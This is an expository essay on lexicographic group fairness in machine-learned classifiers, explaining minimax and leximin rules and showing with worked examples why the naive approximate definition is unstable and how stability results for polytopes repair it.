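# Lexicographic Group Fairness in Learned Classifiers: Why the Naive Definition Is Unstable and How Redefinitions Repair It

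## Group losses and the lexicographic fairness rule

Lexicographic group fairness, or lexifairness, is a criterion for choosing among machine-learned models according to their errors on different groups of people. It selects the models with the smallest worst-group loss, then, among those, the models with the smallest second-worst group loss, and so on down to the best-served group. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) brought the criterion into machine learning, where people estimate losses from data and so need some tolerance for error. Choosing that tolerance is surprisingly hard. The exact rule is simpler because it has no tolerance to choose.

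### Losses, groups and random draws

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "will repay" or "will default". A loss function scores a single prediction, usually as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. The *group loss* of a classifier h on group k, written Lₖ(h), is its average loss over the members of that group.

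A model can have a low average loss over everyone and still have a very high loss on some groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts adverse outcomes for patients, where the overall error rate reveals little about the error rate for older patients or the patients of one clinic. Suppose the model is wrong for half of the patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and for 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is then only a little over 7%.

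The usual setting is one shared model and groups that may overlap. A woman of seventy, for example, counts towards the group losses of both women and the elderly. Training a separate classifier for each group would remove every conflict between groups, but groups defined by race, gender and age overlap, so one person would need several classifiers at once. Diana and colleagues add that the law may forbid using group membership when a decision is made, and that a small group can benefit from data about larger, related groups.

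Each group loss has two versions. The sample loss is the average over the group's members in the data set, and anyone with the data can compute it. The population loss is the average over all the group's members in the population the data set represents, and it is the one that matters once the model is in use. If a group's population error rate is 0.2, the error rate in a random sample of 100 members will typically be off by about 0.04; with 10,000 members, the typical gap is 0.004. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) prove a bound on the gap that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of sampled members, so the smallest group limits how well one can know the largest loss. Assuming that the losses are known does no harm in the exact definitions.

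One more object is needed. A *randomized classifier* is a probability distribution over ordinary classifiers: for each prediction, the operator draws one of them at random and uses its label. Its group loss is the expected loss over the draw. If the draw picks h with probability 1 − p and h′ with probability p, a member of group k faces the loss of h in a share 1 − p of draws and the loss of h′ in the rest, so the group loss is

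(1 − p) · Lₖ(h) + p · Lₖ(h′).

A randomized classifier's expected loss on each group is a weighted average of the losses of the classifiers it draws from, with the same weights for every group. Randomizing can substantially reduce the largest group loss. If one classifier errs on 40% of group A and never on group B, and another does the reverse, choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected error of 20% on each group, half the largest group loss of either classifier alone.

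The *attainable set* is the set of all group-loss vectors that some model achieves. Two deterministic classifiers give two points. If random draws between the classifiers are allowed, the attainable set becomes the line segment between those points. With more classifiers, it becomes the convex hull of their points, which has no gaps or dents.

A randomized classifier's guarantee holds only on average. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an extreme case with k groups and k classifiers, each wrong about every member of a different group and right about everybody else. A uniform draw gives every group an expected loss of 1/k, but whichever single classifier is drawn and kept will be wrong about every member of one group. Larsen and colleagues also prove that turning such a mixture into a single good classifier is computationally hard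 in general, as the number of groups, the richness of the class and the required precision grow together. Their hard cases depend on groups that attach different labels to the same input. When each input has the same label distribution in every group, and the set of possible inputs is finite, they can do the conversion efficiently. Okoroafor also gets a deterministic predictor, without needing more data, for the related goal of competing on each group with the best model for that group, provided the inputs have a computable order.

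### Equal errors and the largest loss

Much work on group fairness defines a classifier as fair if its error rates are equal, or nearly equal, across all groups. This is meant to lower the high error rates, but it may raise the low ones instead. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and focus on cases where harming the better-off group helps no one else. In cancer detection, it would mean missing more cancers in one group of patients so that the error rates match. They examine the possible justifications for levelling down and conclude that these can rarely hold in practice.

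*Minimax fairness* requires the largest group loss to be as small as the model class allows, but does not require group losses to be equal. Martinez and colleagues proposed it for classification in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), along with a condition they called "no unnecessary harm". Under this condition, the classifier must also be Pareto optimal, which means that no other classifier lowers one group's loss without raising another's.

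No group has a higher loss under a minimax model than under an equal-error model. Suppose a model gives every group the same loss g. Its largest group loss is g, and a minimax model makes the largest group loss as small as possible, so every group's loss under the minimax model is at most g. In their paper on minimax fairness, Diana and colleagues use this to give a deliberately absurd recipe for the best equal-error model, which is to find a minimax model and then add errors for every group that is doing better than the worst one.

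Minimax fairness is nearly a complete rule for two groups, but it leaves much undecided for three. As an example, we can take groups A, B and C and three ordinary classifiers, h₀, h₁ and h₂, along with random draws among them.

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Sorted loss vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
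| Even draw of h₁ and h₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |

The last column holds the *sorted loss vector*, which lists the group losses from largest to smallest, regardless of group. The rows for h₁ and h₂ come from an example by Diana and colleagues, with one important difference. In their version, h₂ has a loss very slightly above 0.5 on group A.

Every model in this class has a loss of 0.5 on A, so every model in the table is minimax fair, as is every mixture of them. But their losses on B and C are very different. h₁ misclassifies half of B and none of C, h₂ misclassifies half of C and none of B, and h₀ misclassifies half of every group. h₀ is also the only model in the class with equal errors, because any weight on h₁ brings the loss on C below 0.5 and any weight on h₂ brings the loss on B below 0.5. A strict equal-error rule would therefore force the choice of h₀, even though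 moving from h₁ to h₀ adds errors for C and reduces them for no group.

One way to choose among minimax models is by overall accuracy. In the minimax paper, Diana and colleagues minimize the error over the whole population while keeping every group's loss within a bound. Setting the bound to its minimax value selects the most accurate minimax model, while a looser bound can improve accuracy by letting the worst group's loss rise. Suppose groups A, B and C are disjoint and make up 20%, 50% and 30% of the population. Then the overall error rate is 0.35 for h₁, 0.30 for the even draw and 0.25 for h₂. Choosing by accuracy gives h₂, and group C gets the errors because it is smaller than B. If the sizes of B and C were swapped, the errors would go to B.

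That rule is defensible, but it fits badly with the reason for looking at the worst-off group. In the lexicographic paper, Diana and colleagues ask why concern for the disadvantaged should stop once a single group's loss is fixed, and they propose repeating the minimax step instead.

### The exact rule

Write sⱼ(h) for the j-th entry of the sorted loss vector of h, so that s₁(h) is its largest group loss and, with K groups, s_K(h) its smallest. The definition is recursive:

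- H₀ is the whole model class.
- γⱼ is the smallest value of sⱼ(h) over all models h in Hⱼ₋₁.
- Hⱼ is the set of models in Hⱼ₋₁ with sⱼ(h) = γⱼ.

The minimax loss is γ₁, and H₁ is the set of minimax models. The smallest second-largest loss that any model in H₁ achieves is γ₂, and H₂ is the set of models in H₁ that achieve it. A model is exactly lexifair if sⱼ(h) = γⱼ at every level from 1 to K. The definition can also stop at an earlier level, and level-1 lexifairness is minimax fairness. Because γ₂ is a minimum over H₁ only, a model outside H₁ is excluded even if its second-largest loss is far smaller.

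We first apply the rule to the table without random draws. All three classifiers have a largest loss of 0.5, so γ₁ = 0.5 and H₁ contains all of them. Their second-largest losses are also 0.5, so γ₂ = 0.5 and all three remain. The third-largest loss is 0.5 for h₀ and 0 for h₁ and h₂, so γ₃ = 0. This eliminates h₀, and both h₁ and h₂ are lexifair.

Allowing random draws changes the result. Let w₀, w₁ and w₂ be the probabilities of drawing the three classifiers. The loss on A is always 0.5, the loss on B is 0.5 · (w₀ + w₁) and the loss on C is 0.5 · (w₀ + w₂). The losses on B and C add up to 0.5 · (1 + w₀), so the larger of the two is at least 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only when w₀ = 0 and w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Therefore γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.25 and γ₃ = 0.25, and the even draw is the only lexifair model. Its third entry is worse than that of h₁, but the lexicographic rule settles the comparison at the second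 entry.

The positions in the sorted vector are ranks, and different groups can hold the same rank under different models. The zero at the end of the vector is C's loss under h₁ and B's loss under h₂, so comparing the third entries means comparing the losses of two different groups. In a footnote to *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen stressed that when the rule is applied to persons, its priorities are between positions, and they become priorities between persons only if the same person holds the position in each state. For classifiers, the rule therefore gives no special protection to any named group, and swapping the labels B and C throughout the table does not change the verdict.

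### What a lexifair model guarantees

The recursion alone gives no reason to want its result. Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, prove that it is equivalent to a condition on trade-offs. They work with utilities sorted from smallest to largest. In terms of losses sorted from largest to smallest, a model h is lexifair if and only if, for every other model h′ and every position i where h′ has a smaller loss than h, h′ has a larger loss than h at some earlier position j < i. In other words, no position can improve unless a worse-off position gets worse.

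To prove the equivalence, first suppose h is lexifair and h′ has a smaller loss at position i. The first position where the two sorted vectors differ is then i or earlier. Since h is lexifair, it has the smaller loss at that first difference, so the difference must come before i, and h′ does worse there. Conversely, suppose h has the trade-off property, and consider the first position where its sorted vector differs from that of some h′. If h′ were better there, the trade-off property would require h′ to be worse at an earlier position, but the two vectors agree at all earlier positions. So h is better at the first difference from any such h′, which makes h lexicographically optimal.

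In the table, replacing the even draw with h₁ lowers the third entry from 0.25 to 0 but raises the second from 0.25 to 0.5. Someone who objects to the even draw on behalf of group C has to explain why group B, which starts no better off than C, should bear a higher loss so that C's can fall.

Ideally, the same guarantee would hold for groups and not just for positions. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) defines it for vectors: lowering one component must raise another that was already at least as large. (The paper calls this min-max fairness, which is confusing here because minimax fairness restricts only the largest loss.) This property is stronger, and it can fail. Without random draws, moving from h₁ to h₂ lowers the loss on B from 0.5 to 0, and the only group whose loss rises is C, which had no errors before. So h₁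 fails the test, h₂ fails it by the same argument, and no classifier passes.

Random draws repair this. Radunović and Le Boudec show that every convex and compact set (one that has no dents, is bounded and includes its boundary) contains a vector with the stronger property, and that this vector is the only lexicographic optimum. The even draw is an example, since lowering the loss on B below 0.25 requires more than half the weight on h₂, which raises the loss on C above 0.25. Henzinger and colleagues likewise note that in the convex case each group receives the same value under every optimal solution. Without random draws, only the sorted vector is sure to be the same across optimal solutions, and which group gets which loss may remain arbitrary, as with h₁ and h₂.

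### Origins and objections

The rule is much older than its use in machine learning. Social choice theorists call the utility version leximin. Sen links it to John Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off, though Rawls measured advantage in primary goods such as rights and income, not in utility. Several economists and philosophers derived the rule from axioms in the 1970s, and network engineers then adopted it to allocate bandwidth. *Telecommunications Network Design and Max-Min Optimization Problem* (Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski, 2004) describes a scheme that maximizes the worst service performance, then the second worst, then the third. *Max-min fairness and its applications to routing and load-balancing in communication networks* (Nace and Pióro, 2008) is a tutorial on the method.

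The old objections to leximin also apply to the fairness rule. Sen faulted leximin for its indifference to "how much" and "how many". When applied to losses, it ranks (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) above (0.51, 0, 0), because a rise of one percentage point in the largest loss outweighs the removal of every other error. The same would be true with a thousand other groups instead of two. Sen considered a weaker version, in which the worse-off have priority only when exactly two people are affected. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the weaker version entails the full rule under two standard conditions (the rule must rank the alternatives whatever the utilities are, and the ranking of two alternatives must depend only on the utilities in those two).

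A newer objection is that the losses in the vector may not be comparable across groups, because some groups are harder to predict than others. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) raise it in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, which treats the groups as parties to a bargain, where minimizing the worst group loss corresponds to the Rawlsian solution. In their example, predicting income from age in North Dakota, the possible improvement over a simple baseline is about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the largest *regret*, the gap between a group's loss and the best loss achievable for that group alone, captures 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, who end up worse off than under the baseline. Maximizing the smallest *share* of the possible improvement gives each group 57%.

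I think this objection is serious for anyone who sorts raw error rates, but it doesn't apply to the lexicographic order itself, since one can sort shares of improvement as easily as losses.

Han and colleagues themselves mention this refinement because, with more than two groups, maximizing only the smallest share can leave several solutions. Some of these may leave one group worse off than another solution would, without benefiting any other group.

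## The naive definition of approximate fairness and how it fails

Under the exact rule, a model survives level j only if its j-th largest loss equals γⱼ exactly. A learner cannot check this from data, because the sample gives only an estimate of each group's loss and training stops near a minimum without reaching it. The rule therefore needs a tolerance, but with the obvious way of adding one, which models survive can depend on differences too small to measure.

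### Where the errors come from

Sampling error is largest in small groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates fairness corrections for an early-warning system, has a test set with only 42 people of unknown gender. The base model's false positive rate for them was 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 27%. In a group of 42, one extra mistake raises the error rate by 2.4 percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that intervals computed by resampling, as this one was, become unreliable when the sample is extremely small.

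Optimization adds a second error, even when the data set is fixed. The guarantee for Diana and colleagues' classification algorithm requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly as 1/α⁴, where α is the permitted error. Making α ten times smaller therefore requires about ten thousand times as many rounds, and no finite number guarantees zero error.

Training can also produce different models by chance. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same data and from the same starting weights, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training examples. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings,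 was 1.76 points wide.

More test data would not have removed this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged another test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the ratio of the highest to the lowest group error rate became nine times narrower, but the spread across seeds barely changed. Ordinary validation did not reveal the variation either, since the six runs differed by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training corpus. The experiment covers one family of speech models, and the effect weakened with about twice as much training data, so the spread will not be 4.68 points in every setting. But a gap of 0.2 points, less than a twentieth of that spread, is enough to break the naive definition in the example below.

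### The definition

In the lexicographic paper, Diana and colleagues begin with the definition most people would write down first, and label it flawed. Compute the exact targets γ₁, γ₂ and so on, then add the same tolerance α to each. A model h is approximately lexifair up to level ℓ if

sⱼ(h) ≤ γⱼ + α for every j from 1 to ℓ.

This is the *naive definition*. Setting α = 0 recovers the exact rule. A model may fall below a target by any margin, and only an excess counts against it. Henzinger and colleagues state the same condition for utilities, which they call element-wise approximation, and note that it may be too strong for a learner to satisfy.

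At level 1, the naive definition is the usual notion of approximate minimax fairness, and it works well. It can always be satisfied when an exactly lexifair model exists, because that model meets every target. The difficulty comes from the targets at later levels, which depend on exactly which models remain after the earlier levels.

Papers that state only the exact rule leave this difficulty to whoever implements it. Han and colleagues, for instance, define their refinement by exact maximization at each step.

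### Two mistakes in a thousand

The example that Diana and colleagues use to show the flaw is a small change to the three-group table above. Drop h₀, keep h₁ and h₂ with all random draws between them, and give h₂ a slightly different loss on group A:

| Classifier | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0.5 + g | 0 | 0.5 |

If p is the probability of drawing h₂, the group losses are

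- A: 0.5 + g · p
- B: 0.5 · (1 − p)
- C: 0.5 · p

In the paper, the gap g is twice the tolerance α, so α = 0.001 gives g = 0.002. In a data set with 1,000 members of A, h₁ misclassifies 500 and h₂ misclassifies 502.

Any positive p raises the loss on A above 0.5, so under the exact rule the only minimax model is h₁, with p = 0. Since H₁ has only one member, there is no choice left at levels 2 and 3, and the two extra mistakes on group A also determine the losses on B and C. The targets are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

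If the learner slightly overestimates the minimax loss and caps the largest loss at 0.501, p can be as large as 0.5. The second-largest loss is now the larger of the losses on B and C, and it is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.5, which also determines the third loss. The sorted losses are then (0.501, 0.25, 0.25), so an error of 0.001 at level 1 has halved the second loss and raised the third from 0 to 0.25.

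In between, the third loss rises in proportion to the slack. A cap of 0.5 + ε lets p rise to ε/g, so the third loss is 0.5 · ε/g until it reaches 0.25. The factor 0.5/g doubles when the gap g is halved. With g = 0.002 the factor is 250, so a slack of only 0.0001 raises the third loss by 0.025.

For a fixed gap g, a small enough slack is therefore enough. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, point out that Diana and colleagues choose the classifiers in their example after setting the slack. They prove that when the model class consists of all random draws from a fixed, finite set of classifiers, the sorted losses approach their targets as the slack shrinks to zero. But a learner who doesn't know g cannot tell how small the slack has to be.

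The learner also cannot avoid this problem by guessing a low cap. When g = 0.002, no model in the class meets a cap of 0.4999, and only a cap of exactly 0.5 leads to the targets in the definition.

Compared with h₁, the even draw halves the loss on B from 0.5 to 0.25, raises the loss on C from 0 to 0.25 and adds one mistake in a thousand on group A. Many people who care about the worst-off would accept that trade. The naive definition excludes it because the third loss may not exceed 0.001. With α = 0.001, the definition allows only models with p ≤ 0.002, which draw h₂ at most once in 500 times.

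Loosening α to 0.002 makes the result stranger. The cap on the largest loss is now 0.502, which h₂ alone and every mixture meet. The third loss must be at most 0.002, which holds only when p is at most 0.004 or at least 0.996. The definition therefore accepts models that give nearly all the avoidable errors to either B or C, but rejects every model that shares them more evenly.

### Moving the gap through zero

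The paper's example has a positive gap g, but the same formulas hold for any g. At g = 0, the two classifiers tie on A and the example reduces to the earlier table without h₀, where the even draw (p = 0.5) is the only lexifair model.

At g = −0.002, h₂ is the better classifier for A. Drawing it more often lowers the loss on A and raises the loss on C, so the largest loss falls until the two are equal. They are equal when 0.5 − 0.002p = 0.5p, so p = 0.5/0.502, or about 0.996.

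| | g = 0.002 | g = 0 | g = −0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by h₂ on 1,000 members of A | 502 | 500 | 498 |
| Optimal probability p of drawing h₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Loss on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.498 |
| Loss on B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Loss on C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| Sorted loss vector | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.498, 0.498, 0.002) |

Each column differs from the previous one by two labels in a thousand. Over the two steps, B's loss falls from 0.5 to almost zero, and C bears the high loss instead. Shrinking the gap does not make this change smaller. At g = −0.00002 the optimal p is 0.99996, and at g = 0.00002 it is still 0.

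The sorted loss vectors in the first and last columns differ by at most 0.002 in any entry, so comparing them alone would show almost no change. In the earlier table without random draws, h₁ and h₂ were exactly tied. Here the rule ranks one strictly above the other in both columns. Both classifiers do about equally badly on group A, but a tiny difference in their losses there decides whether B or C bears the errors.

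Chance would often produce the wrong column. Suppose the true gap is 0.002, the sample contains 1,000 members of A and happens to give the exact losses on B and C, and the two classifiers make their mistakes on A independently. The standard error of the measured gap is then about 0.022, eleven times the true gap. In about 46% of samples, h₂ makes fewer mistakes on A than h₁, and the exact rule gives a p close to 1. In about 2%, the classifiers tie and the rule gives a p of 0.5. Only the remaining 53% lead to h₁. The sample would need about 500,000 members of A for the true gap to be as large as two standard errors.

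An exact tie is thus the rarer accident. More often, noise hands the errors to the wrong group outright.

### Fair on the sample, unfair in the population

The tie is still the clearest case of a guarantee that fails to carry over from the sample to the population. Suppose the sample has g = 0 and the learner makes no optimization error. It returns the even draw, which is exactly lexifair on the sample. In the population, the true gap is 0.002. The sample losses on B and C are all correct, and no mixture's sample loss on A is off by more than 0.002.

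| | Largest loss | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw, in the population | 0.501 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Limit with α = 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.001 |

The model meets the first limit exactly and the second by a wide margin, but it misses the third by 0.249. The size of the miss barely depends on the measurement error. With a gap of 0.00002 and a tolerance of 0.00001, the miss would be 0.24999.

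Exchanging the two data sets moves the failure to level 2. If the sample has g = 0.002 and the population has g = 0, the learner returns h₁. The second-largest loss of h₁ is 0.5, while the population target is 0.25, so with α = 0.001 it again exceeds the allowed value by 0.249.

A learner can choose a p that passes whether g is 0 or 0.002 only if the tolerance α is at least 0.125. If g = 0, the second limit requires p to lie within 2α of 0.5. If g = 0.002, the third limit requires p to lie within 2α of 0 or 1. Both conditions can hold only if 4α is at least 0.5. At α = 0.125, p = 0.25 passes in both cases, but a tolerance of 12.5 percentage points on each group's error rate is too loose to be of much use. A smaller positive gap would not lower this minimum.

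When the sample is too small to distinguish the two populations, no method of choosing a model from it can reliably satisfy the naive definition in both, however much computing power the learner has. Diana and colleagues similarly conclude that the targets themselves can be entirely different in the sample and in the population.

This problem can occur with only two groups. In an example by Henzinger and colleagues, restated in terms of losses, one option gives the groups losses of 1 and 0, and the other gives both groups a loss of 0.99. The exact rule picks the second option because its largest loss is lower by 0.01. If the loss measured as 1 were really 0.98, the rule should have picked the first option, and the second group would have had no loss instead of 0.99.

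### Stable values and unstable choices

The minimax value γ₁ is stable, even in these examples. If no group loss of any model changes by more than β when one data set replaces another, then γ₁ changes by at most β. The best model on the old data has a largest loss of at most γ₁ + β on the new data, so the new minimax value is at most γ₁ + β. The same argument with the data sets swapped shows that it is at least γ₁ − β. In the example, γ₁ is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.498.

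The sorted losses of any one model are stable too. Its j-th largest loss can't change by more than β. If it rose by more, at least j groups would have started with losses above the old j-th largest, but at most j − 1 groups can. The same reasoning rules out a larger fall. Sorting therefore causes none of the instability, and a learner who fixes a model in advance can estimate all of its sorted losses from a good enough sample.

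A small change in the errors moves their minimum by at most the same amount, but it can completely change the set of minimizers. H₁ contains only h₁ at g = 0.002, every mixture at g = 0, and only the mixture with p ≈ 0.996 at g = −0.002. Since γ₂ is a minimum over H₁, it goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.498, while γ₃ goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.002. The naive definition uses these numbers as targets to be met within α, although they vary by hundreds of times α.

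If the data are fixed and the only error is a slightly high cap, the third-largest loss is the first that can rise sharply. Raising the cap on the largest loss admits more models, so the smallest achievable second loss can only fall or stay the same. If it falls, the cap on the second loss at level 3 becomes stricter, and the smallest achievable third loss may be much higher. This is why Diana and colleagues need three groups for their example. Abernethy and colleagues find the same division between the first two positions and the rest for a method that minimizes a sum of exponentials. For any attainable set with a lexicographic optimum, the two largest losses converge to their targets at a guaranteed rate, but convergence from the third position on can be arbitrarily slow.

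In all three cases some model satisfies the definition, and at g = 0.002 h₁ satisfies it exactly. But a learner cannot reliably find or certify such a model. An auditor checking h₁, for example, must first estimate the targets. If the auditor estimates γ₁ as 0.501 and computes the later targets from it, both come out at 0.25. Against these targets, h₁ fails at level 2 with a loss of 0.5, and the even draw passes at every level. Both verdicts are wrong under the definition, though the auditor's only mistake was an error of 0.001 in γ₁, the one stable target.

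The auditor's procedure is more stable than the definition it is meant to apply. If a learner caps the largest loss at 0.001 above the true minimax value and then minimizes the second-largest loss, it chooses p = 0.5 in all three columns of the table. That model satisfies the naive definition with α = 0.001 at g = 0, but not at g = 0.002 or g = −0.002.

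## When small errors change the lexicographic optimum

The jumps described above come from the priority of earlier positions over later ones, not from sorting or the minimax step. Even a tiny gain at one position outweighs any loss at the positions after it.

### No exchange rate between positions

Henzinger and colleagues isolate the cause with a two-group example in which the rule chooses between losses of (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.99). It picks the second option, which lowers one group's loss by 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.99.

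The 0.01 could be any positive number t, even one in a billion, and the rule would still prefer the second option, now (1 − t, 1 − t), to (1, 0). At t = 0 the preference reverses. The second option becomes (1, 1), so the largest losses tie, and the rule prefers (1, 0) because its second-largest loss is smaller.

An ordering is *continuous* if this can't happen. That is, if two sequences of loss vectors converge and each vector in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit must be at least as good as the second. The lexicographic ordering violates this condition, but plain minimax satisfies it, because the largest entry of a vector never changes by more than the largest change in any entry. Minimax prefers (1 − t, 1 − t) for positive t and is indifferent at t = 0.

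The failure also means that no numerical score can reproduce the lexicographic ordering on all loss vectors. Suppose some score gave better vectors lower numbers. For each m between 0 and 1, (m, 0) would score lower than (m, m), leaving an interval between the two scores. If m is smaller than n, then (m, m) is better than (n, 0), so the interval for m would lie entirely below the interval for n. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of m and only countably many rational numbers. A training objective that rates each model with a single number can therefore only approximate the rule.

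The discontinuity does harm only when the largest losses of two models are nearly equal. If every measured loss is within β of the true one, and the largest losses of two models differ by more than 2β, the measured losses rank the models correctly. Such near-ties may be rare among a handful of separate classifiers, but they are unavoidable among randomized classifiers, because slightly changing the probabilities always gives another model with almost the same largest loss.

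### Searching with a tolerance

In their paper on lexicographic optimization, Abernethy and colleagues ask when a search that is slightly inaccurate at each level still ends near the optimum. They study a standard method that finds one position at a time. Restated for losses, with a tolerance ε, the method has K rounds for K groups:

- In round 1, find a model whose largest loss is within ε of the smallest possible.
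- In round k, consider only models whose k − 1 largest losses are no greater than those of the model from round k − 1. Among these, find one whose k-th largest loss is within ε of the smallest possible.
- Return the model from round K.

The caps in each round are losses that a model has achieved, so the learner does not need the exact targets. With ε = 0, the method returns exactly the lexicographic optima. With a positive ε, several models may qualify in a round, so the analysis must cover every model the search could return.

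The search could return a given model if and only if, at each position k, no model that does at least as well as it at the k − 1 larger positions beats it by more than ε at position k. A model that meets this condition can be the choice in every round. Conversely, the caps only tighten as the search goes on, so any model it returns must meet the condition.

Abernethy and colleagues judge the returned model by a one-sided distance, which is the largest amount by which any of its sorted losses exceeds the corresponding target, or zero if none does. A model's distance is at most α exactly when it satisfies the naive definition with tolerance α. The distance is zero only for a lexicographic optimum.

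Swapping the two vectors can greatly change this distance. The option (1, 0) exceeds the target (0.99, 0.99) by only 0.01, but if (1, 0) is the target, the option (0.99, 0.99) exceeds it by 0.99.

An attainable set is *lexicographically stable* if, for every δ > 0, there is a tolerance ε > 0 such that every model the search could return at that tolerance has a distance below δ. A learner can then satisfy the naive definition by searching accurately enough, whereas in an unstable set some fixed excess remains possible however small the tolerance.

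### Why two groups are safe from this kind of damage

Errors in this search, like a slightly high cap on the largest loss, can push a loss far above its target only from the third position on. The two largest losses end at most ε above their targets, so every attainable set for two groups is stable, provided it has a lexicographic optimum. The choice of model can still be unstable. In the example by Henzinger and colleagues, a search with a tolerance of 0.01 could return either (1, 0) or (0.99, 0.99), so the second group's loss could be 0 or 0.99. The one-sided distance barely reflects this difference, because most of it is an improvement on the target.

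The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the losses and errs only in the search. Suppose the first option's true losses are (0.98, 0). A tolerance of 0.01 lets the search pick (0.99, 0.99) in round 1, but round 2 finds the second-largest loss of 0 and corrects the mistake. If the learner instead measures the 0.98 as 1, even an exact search returns (0.99, 0.99). Lexicographic stability therefore covers optimization error on a fixed data set, but only part of sampling error.

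### Why polytopes are stable

Stability is easy to prove when only one loss vector achieves the minimax value. As the tolerance shrinks, the largest loss of every possible result approaches γ₁. If the attainable set is closed and bounded, the results must then approach the only vector whose largest loss is γ₁, which is the lexicographic optimum. The three-group example with a positive gap g is such a case because h₁ is its only minimax model.

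When many vectors share the minimax value, stability depends on the shape of the set. The convergence result for random draws from finitely many classifiers relies on a theorem by Abernethy and colleagues that every convex polytope is stable. A convex polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, such as a segment, a triangle or a cube.

The proof is by contradiction. If a polytope were unstable, the search could keep returning vectors that miss a target by at least some fixed δ, even as the tolerance shrank to zero. Because the polytope is closed and bounded, some of these vectors would converge to a vector x̂ in the polytope that also misses a target. Let x* be the true optimum. Order the groups from largest to smallest loss at x̂, breaking ties by their losses at x*, and let k be the first group on which the two vectors differ.

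At x*, the losses of group k and all later groups must be strictly below group k's loss at x̂. If one of them equalled it, the average of x̂ and x* would be lexicographically better than x*, which is impossible. So one can improve on x̂ by holding the earlier groups' losses fixed and bringing all the remaining losses below group k's loss at x̂.

The vectors returned by the search approach x̂, but they have almost no such room for improvement. If they had more, a rival vector would improve on them by more than the tolerance at position k, and they would fail the test above. The room for improvement would then have to shrink to zero as the vectors approach x̂, yet remain positive at x̂. This can't happen in a polytope, because a small change in the earlier groups' losses reduces the room for improving the others only slightly. This contradiction proves the theorem.

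### Two sets that are unstable at every tolerance

Abernethy and colleagues give two sets, with utilities between −1 and 1, where the room for improvement does vanish abruptly. Rescaling the utilities to losses between 0 and 1 makes the optimum in both sets (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same vector as for h₁ in the three-group example.

The simpler set is a path made of two line segments. The version in the paper has at least eight groups, which a further claim about the exponential loss requires, but three groups are enough for instability:

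| Point | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| End | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

From the start to the corner, only the loss on C changes. From the corner to the end, the loss on A rises and the loss on B falls, while the loss on C stays at 0.25.

An exact search stays on the segment between the start and the corner, where the largest loss is 0.5, and then finds the start. If the search instead accepts a largest loss of 0.5 + ε, it can move slightly beyond the corner, to losses of 0.5 + ε on A and 0.5 − 0.5ε on B. This lowers the cap on the second-largest loss to 0.5 − 0.5ε, which rules out the whole segment, including the optimum. The loss on C is then 0.25 for any positive ε.

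Allowing random draws would fix this problem by making the attainable set a triangle, to which the polytope theorem applies. Drawing the end point with probability 4ε and the start point otherwise gives losses of (0.5 + ε, 0.5 − 0.5ε, ε), so the same small gain for B raises C's loss by only ε.

The other set is already convex, so further random draws don't change it. Write the losses as 0.5 + a on A, 0.5 − b on B and c on C, where a, b and c lie between 0 and 0.5. The set contains every combination with b² ≤ a · c. When a = 0, b must also be 0, and c can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The lexicographic optimum therefore has a = b = c = 0.

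For positive a, the smallest possible loss on C is b²/a. This ratio has no single limit as a and b approach 0. If b shrinks in proportion to a, the ratio goes to 0, but if b shrinks in proportion to the square root of a, the ratio can stay at any positive value up to 1/2. In their proof, Abernethy and colleagues use a family of models for which the ratio is always 1/8. A search with any small tolerance ε can return the model with a = 2ε² and b = ε/2, whose loss on C is 1/8 instead of 0.

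A learner that uses all of its slack in round 1 and then optimizes exactly does worse. With a = 0.01, it minimizes the second-largest loss by giving B and C equal losses of about 0.434. With a = 0.0001, both losses are about 0.493. As the slack shrinks, the third-largest loss approaches 0.5, and it drops to 0 only when the slack is exactly zero.

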